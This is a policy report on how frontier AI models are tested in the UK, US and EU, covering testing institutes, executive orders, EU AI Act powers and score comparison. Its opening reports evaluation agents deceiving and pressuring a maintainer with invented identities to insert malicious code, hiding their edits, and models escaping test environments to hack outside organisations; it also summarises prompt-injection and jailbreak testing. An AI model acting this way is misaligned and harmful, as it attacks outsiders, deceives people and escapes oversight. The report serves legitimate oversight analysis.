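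They then found that agents had been acting against real people since 25 July. In the worst case, described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

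AISI counted 19 such actions in ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. This suggests a rate of about one in five runs for Mythos 5, but repeated runs are a fair measure of how often a model does something only if each run starts afresh, and these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

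Several mistakes contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, though other agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI monitored its systems in general but could not follow an evaluation as it ran. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

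AISI also had some warning of the July incident. In April it reported that an agent in an isolated test environment had, despite countermeasures, identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed some of the institute's research. The link would have been harder to see at the time, because the experiment concerned what an agent can learn, while the July incident concerned what it might do.

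AISI disclosed the incident in August and planned an outside review by METR. It also published a 35-page technical report, according to Pinsent Masons. It paused its highest-risk hacking tests until it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute finished the first phase of this work with help from the NCSC and resumed most testing in the week of 1 October. That was about nine weeks after the alarm.

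OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during the nine-week pause, so AISI could not run its riskiest tests on the model at launch. GPT-6 Astra later solved AISI's hardest network. AISI continued other work, and on 28 September it published a new evaluation, clearly prompted by the incident, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The pause was still the right decision, since a government cannot reasonably test whether models are dangerous by letting them attack the public. But an update schedule has to allow for such pauses, and AISI has no public substitute for its hacking tests during them.

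### The White House request

Just as AISI was preparing to resume, it lost access to some new models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

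A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners received the models. The official also gave a second reason, "Because they're American companies". The security argument has some force. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and each additional organisation with access is another place from which the model could leak. AISI's July incident can't have helped its case, although the official's reported explanation was about American systems.

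British officials and others in the UK worry that the country runs much of the same software and would be defending it without knowing what the newest models could do. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Stan says that earlier in the year the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

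The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI already did not have Mythos 5.1 before the first report, so the interruption was longer for at least one model.

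When a model is released publicly, AISI can test it then, so a few weeks' delay does little damage. AISI loses the chance to have weaknesses fixed before release and may have to test with the safeguards on, but it can still publish results. Mythos 5.1, however, had no public release. As companies restrict their most capable models to selected customers, a tester without a private arrangement may be unable to examine them, and its assessment of the frontier will cover only the models that companies think safe enough to release publicly.

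Good relations with the companies did not prevent this. AISI had spent nearly three years earning their trust, but Anthropic apparently complied when its own government made the request. Only legislation could give AISI the power to demand access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, suggest that AISI should meanwhile do more work that does not depend on early access, such as setting standards for private testing firms and developing ways to verify what AI agents do. This would give AISI more users at home, which helped several of the older assessment offices survive, but ministers would still not learn from it what the newest model can do.

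## What happened to the US government's testing centre?

The White House wanted the US government to test new models before AISI did. The American centre with the most experience of such testing, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of NIST. It opened in the same month as AISI and has tested many of the same companies' models. But it has no permanent director and far less money than AISI, and in June the administration told it to stop publishing its reports on models.

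### Three names and a small budget

The Commerce Department created the centre in November 2023, on President Biden's instructions, as the US AI Safety Institute, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. President Trump cancelled Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute carried on. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that it had been bracing for job cuts and looked vulnerable because most of its staff were still on probation. By March it had avoided the cuts, thanks partly to support from Congress and the technology industry.

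In June 2025 the administration renamed the testing centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time of "censorship and regulations" in the name of national security, and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation in commercial AI while keeping it secure (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that people expected CAISI to drop safety work in favour of promoting the industry, but it kept testing models.

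On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre therefore took its third name that autumn, changing from CAISI to CAISSI.

Congress set aside up to $10 million for the centre in 2024, and under its new name it still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre. The centre's staff are well regarded, though, and include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human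 intentions.

In mid-2026, members of Congress were considering a bill that would write the centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Another draft would have authorised $100 million.

### What the companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. Each promised the institute access to its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements. About a year later, the two companies described security fixes they had made after tests by the American and British teams, as NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported.

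On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, although xAI had already signed one by March 2025. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that companies often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. A model with safeguards may refuse a hacking task it could easily do, so testers who see only refusals learn little about its ability. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use secret information about weapons or software flaws. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI runs. Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for this kind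 of work.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Most of the evaluations apparently stayed private. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the announcement of the new agreements soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation.

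### Two published evaluations

The joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 with AISI came out 13 days after the model's release in December 2024. The American team tested o1 on 40 publicly available hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. A difference of four challenges is weak evidence of greater skill. Because the challenges were public, some of the solutions may also have been in the models' training data.

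CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, was much broader. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private tests it had built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking.

To test security, CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and planted malicious instructions in the material they had to read. On average, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8%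 for the American models.

V3.1 had been available for 40 days when the report came out, and the model used in the security tests was four months old. The day before publication, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the comparison was already slightly out of date. But the warning about hijacked agents still mattered to any business that had installed the older models. Other researchers could check the warning because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights.

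### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that gave the main role in assessing models' hacking abilities to other agencies. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects military networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies.

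A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners, and the public release may come much later. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing system.

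NIST has only a consulting role in designing the tests and the framework. It is not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult about the determination itself.

Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but less likely enough to write harder ones. The Congressional Research Service warned that dangerous models could escape review if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The order also covers only hacking, so a model unusually good at biology but ordinary at hacking might never qualify for review.

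The agencies have to "maintain" the tests, but Trump set no date or interval for revising the threshold. If models keep improving at hacking as fast as AISI has found, more and more of them will cross a threshold fixed in August 2026, until the label no longer distinguishes the most dangerous ones. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has updated it.

### The halt to public reports

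Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal on 9 June that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

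Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected at the end of the month. In a letter reprinted in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he argued that published findings help other researchers and had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA's expertise was essential and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

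Despite the halt, NIST published CAISI's joint assessment with AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in late July. CAISI was evidently allowed to publish a result that favoured the leading American models.

Officials had described the halt as a pause while they carried out the order. The White House announced in early August that the testing framework was complete, but three months later the centre had not resumed publishing its research.

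### A framework without a public text

The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework for companies, so many people outside government expected to read the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

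The names of the trusted partners were also secret, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and much of the industry therefore did not know which companies would get the most powerful models early. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the documents under the freedom of information law. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The cyber director's office later refused to release key documents despite reaching an agreement with the group that month, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

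### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September Trump met the leaders of the largest AI companies and announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to maintain controls that keep their models behaving as intended, and to fix problems promptly. They also agreed to work with outside auditors, who would check that the controls worked and that models did not break into other systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and promised a board to oversee AI safety.

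TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking the agreement. Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and don't have to publish the findings. Such an audit could still catch faults that a government tester would miss, because an auditor inside a company may be able to see how its monitoring works day to day. But it does not replace a capability assessment, because a company's controls might pass an audit without the public learning anything about what its newest model can do.

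### Who runs the centre

The centre had three leaders in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, led it for four days in April before the White House removed him. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

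The White House had become involved in running the centre before the halt in June. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that around April Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage it. Budd addressed his June letter to these two rather than to Lutnick, so he seems to have known who was making the decisions.

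The same 12 October report said that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials, described a looser arrangement in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts may describe different stages of the same change, but in both the White House gains control over a centre that still formally belongs to the Commerce Department.

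### The arguments over secrecy and control

Some secrecy is necessary. A detailed description of how a model broke into a power company's network could help an attacker do the same, and test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Companies also have to trust the government with unannounced models. A foreign intelligence service could use published scores to identify which models are worth stealing.

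But these reasons apply much more strongly to the tests than to the results. AISI keeps its most dangerous tasks private but still publishes success rates for named models, and the National Cyber Security Centre has used those rates in its advice to organisations. A classified American result could reach the federal government and some trusted partners, but a small hospital or software company outside that group would not know it needed to act.

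The case for central control is better. If a model can attack critical systems, the people deciding how to respond need the test results within days, and passing them through the Commerce Department delays them. Supporters of the change also told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the centre has had little prominence or money so far.

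A company also benefits from having one government contact to tell it what to submit and when, but CAISI already had that job in May. A month later Trump gave the NSA, the Treasury and CISA responsibility for a new review, which probably left companies with more agencies to deal with. OpenAI, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, called for the government to strengthen CAISI.

Some critics worry most about political interference, and told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. None of them cited a case of this, but secrecy would make one hard to find. Critics with different politics objected to the administration's approach. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute criticised the decision to keep the framework private (Londoño, 2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued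 that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests had undermined trust in its oversight.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work for the government under long-term contracts. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

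The Federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. A company that runs a water system, for example, could then find out whether it qualified for early access and challenge a refusal.

Both proposals would improve the process without exposing any test. The Federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time, which matters because the whole review lasts only 30 days. The research centres would be independent of the developers but not of the government, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays for much of their work. They might catch a technical error in the NSA's tests, but they could hardly publish a finding that the White House wanted to keep private.

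### What officials and the public could see

CAISI's tests were probably current until at least July. It had examined unreleased models by May, two people familiar with its work told Transformer that summer that testing was continuing, and the Kimi K3 assessment came out about a week after the model. It is harder to judge how thorough the tests were. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but the difference would also fit with its much smaller staff. Since then the centre has lost its director and published no results for GPT-6 Astra or its successor, so outsiders have little basis for saying whether its tests are still current.

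Officials received at least some of the centre's results. When the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI had apparently tested the technology a few days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. He also held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders, in which the evaluations had little influence. Moving the centre's officials to the White House could give evaluations more influence, because testers working near the cyber director could answer questions before a decision was made, as OTA's analysts did for Congress.

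The move does not help the public, which could check little of the centre's work even before June. Outsiders could repeat parts of the DeepSeek evaluation because the models were open, but they could not check a test of an unreleased American model with its safeguards removed. In the only model assessment known to have come out after the halt, a Chinese model did worse than its American rivals. That result may be accurate, but if the government publishes only results that favour American companies, even accurate results will give readers a misleading picture of the frontier.

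## What do legal powers add to voluntary access?

AISI and CAISI can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the European Commission has been able to demand access since 2 August 2026, and it can fine companies that refuse. So far the Commission has used the law to ask questions and has not announced any model tests. Companies must also report to the Commission on their own models, and a code of practice specifies when those reports need updating.

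### From a question to a fine

The Act's strictest duties cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties, can start with an informal conversation, which the Act calls a structured dialogue. *Article 91* then allows the Commission to demand a company's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must explain why it wants the information, set a deadline and warn the company that it can be fined for wrong or incomplete answers.

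If the answers are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to test the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The Office can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk, even if it does not suspect the company of breaking a rule. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and any access that the company's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a company cannot comply by offering a service too slow to test. And it can make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, which would help keep the test questions secret from the company. AISI can only negotiate for that protection.

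The Commission can tell a company to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. It can also fine the company up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Before deciding on a fine, it has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In an emergency, if there is initial evidence of an infringement, it can act before opening formal proceedings and can keep a model off the market.

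A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during that year. But the panel's members did not take up their posts until 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so the panel could not send alerts for the first ten months.

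### Reports that companies must keep current

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) commits companies that sign it to giving the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they release a model. Following the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the EU AI Act's binding duties. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

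The report must include all evaluation results that bear on systemic risks, an account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Listing these conditions is a good rule for any assessment that will become outdated, because the people who know the evidence best have to say in advance what would make their conclusion wrong.

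A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its explanation. The code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed or will change, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at run time.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
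- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- Evaluation methods have improved materially, or other developments suggest that the assessment was inaccurate.

The last example covers findings that were too low from the start. If a company discovered that poor settings had lowered a model's score, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, it might have to revise its report even though the model had not changed.

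When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the new version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time", which the code does not define. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the new report.

Companies must also update their reports on their most capable models within six months, but the exceptions are generous. A company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one is less than a month away, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, a company will usually report on a new model long before the old model's update is due.

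Each update to the Model Report has a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. This makes the report close to a versioned assessment, except that the company writes it and the public doesn't see all of it. The code requires companies to publish summaries only "as necessary". The company is also the first to judge whether it has grounds for an update.

Outside evaluators provide some check on this. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rule that companies must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and give them access to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Companies are excused if they have already shown that a comparable model is safe, or if they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are so few.

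### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission announced on 1 September that it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

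Specific incidents prompted the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

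Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defence. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the incidents, which happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code partly supports the Commission, since its signatories accept that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law it is meant to implement. The companies may also have an argument based on timing, because both incidents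 took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. AISI also found this in July, when its agents acted against real people. A law that applies only from release would not cover these events unless the developer later put the same model on the market, and it might not cover them even then.

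### Who would run the tests

Virkkunen told the European Parliament before August that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. In late July the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have only about 80 people. AISI has more technical staff than that, although it has no law to enforce.

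The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in that unit. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to copy AISI's recruitment methods, including higher pay, quicker hiring and trips to California to meet candidates. They also complained that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening" at the frontier.

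The Commission has hired contractors to fill part of this gap. Its tender, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, divided the work into six lots. Five each cover one type of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider effects on society. The sixth pays for software and computing to test AI agents. The contractors on the five risk lots write tests that only the Commission can see, run complex evaluations on request and brief it regularly on new models and elicitation techniques.

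FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads the work on risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), lists SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk, as partners. The work will last three years and include assessments of frontier models.

The whole tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. If all six contracts last three years, that is about €3 million a year. This is much less than AISI's budget, though it excludes the cost of the AI Office's own staff. The Commission can probably pay for a thorough test of one or two models when it suspects a problem, but it would struggle to test every new frontier model within a week or so, as AISI has sometimes done.

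### Reporting laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to report publicly on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and describe how involved outside evaluators were. Developers do not have to use outside evaluators, and the state cannot demand a model to test.

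SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, an area that the EU dispute leaves in doubt. Large developers must send California's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less than California usually allows.

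*Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, from The Decoder, describes Anthropic's proposal for a federal law with similar duties. The table compares the proposal's intervals with those in California and the EU.

| Duty | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by release | To the public by release | Published for high-risk models |
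| Regular risk report | Every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Every three months on internal use | At least every six months |
| Review of safety framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | – |
| Report of a serious incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days |

A developer can meet many of the European and Californian duties with the same paperwork. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws on both. However, the deadlines for reporting incidents differ. The European code gives a company five days to report a serious cyberattack that involved its model, so a company that took the full 15 days California allows would miss the European deadline.

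### Proposals for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a stronger law in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes required risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of any that failed safety tests.

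Anthropic also wants to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator, so its earlier proposal included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. This would improve on Trump's Joint Commitment, which apparently lets companies choose their own auditors. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules, since a large company can afford to comply more easily than a small rival.

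*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Its prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill but could meet resistance from the White House.

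Even a mandatory test may achieve little if the tester is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that would require the American testing centre to evaluate every frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The rule's effect would therefore depend on whether the centre could keep up, and with its small budget it might well miss deadlines during a busy month.

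Britain has no comparable law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced a bill. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that the government wanted international principles first.

### Whether compulsion secures access

The Commission's experience with OpenAI and Anthropic is modest evidence that compelling companies to respond works. Both companies had volunteered documents that the AI Office found inadequate, and both replied when it made a formal demand. Outsiders cannot tell how much information the replies added.

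A legal power might also have helped AISI when the White House asked companies to withhold new models from it. A company that faced a fine in Britain would have had a reason to refuse the request, but it could also have kept the model out of Britain. The EU has the same weakness, because the code's reporting duties depend on a model being put on the European market. The Commission might therefore have had no more right than AISI to test Mythos 5.1, which had no public release.

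Critics of compulsion say it leads to litigation. This is plausible, since lawyers were disputing the Act's reach within three months of enforcement starting. The Commission's procedure for fines also takes time, because it includes written replies, access to the file and rules about which outside lawyers may see confidential documents. By the time the Commission was assessing OpenAI's answers about the July incident, the company had released two new flagship models. These delays matter less for tests, because the Commission can demand access to a model without first opening a case for a fine.

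Legal powers may also slow the exchange of technical knowledge. A company can tell AISI about a weakness without handing evidence to a regulator. An incomplete reply to the Commission could bring a fine, so lawyers will probably check an engineer's answers first. The Commission seems to want to preserve informal contact, since it did not send its first requests to developers it was already talking to. It is too early to know whether those conversations will stay as frank now that the Commission can punish developers for what it learns.

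Legal definitions also go out of date. The code's safety chapter drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to between five and 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, leaving a small AI Office to oversee many models that were no longer near the frontier. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but that only delays the problem. A threshold based on training also captures little of what a model gains from better tools or more computing at run time.

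Legislators can reduce this problem by making definitions easy to change. The drafters suggested that the Commission raise the threshold, consider capability measures, and review the code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027. The code's triggers for updating a Model Report should stay useful longer than either threshold, because they depend on whether a company's reasons for thinking a model safe still hold.

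## How can results be compared when both models and tests change?

Under the EU's code, a company may have to revise its report on a model when better methods show that an old result was inaccurate. Anyone who compares the two versions of the report then has to work out whether the model changed, the test changed, or both. Suppose the best model completed 40% of an assessor's hacking tasks in January and a newer one completed 60% in June. The newer model may well be better at hacking, but the score may also have risen because the assessor dropped some faulty tasks or used ten times as much computing, or because the questions leaked into the newer model's training data.

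### What goes wrong with raw scores

A saturated test can't show how much the strongest models have improved. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026, before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It judged that Mythos 5 was roughly in line with the existing trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this. Assessors whose tests have saturated have to rely more on information from the developer.

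Leaks of test tasks into training data are harder to spot. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so METR (2026) checked how much its results changed without them. Most results changed by 5% to 10%, but the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate because the model did well on similar work elsewhere. The check could not distinguish a leak from a real strength in one kind of task.

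Developers also change models without renaming them, as Anthropic did with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the model as "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", so readers can tell that a later version may exist. And testers keep improving their tools and raising their computing budgets, which can change a score as much as a new model does.

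### Linking tests through anchor models

Exam boards have a similar problem when this year's candidates sit a different paper from last year's, and one remedy is to have some candidates sit both. AI testers can do this with an anchor model, an older model that they run on both the old and the new test. A simple version of the method gives each model an ability *a* and each test a difficulty *b*. The model's chance of completing a task is then

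*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty succeeds half the time. Rearranging the formula gives *a* − *b* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), so each score determines the difference between a model's ability and a test's difficulty. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

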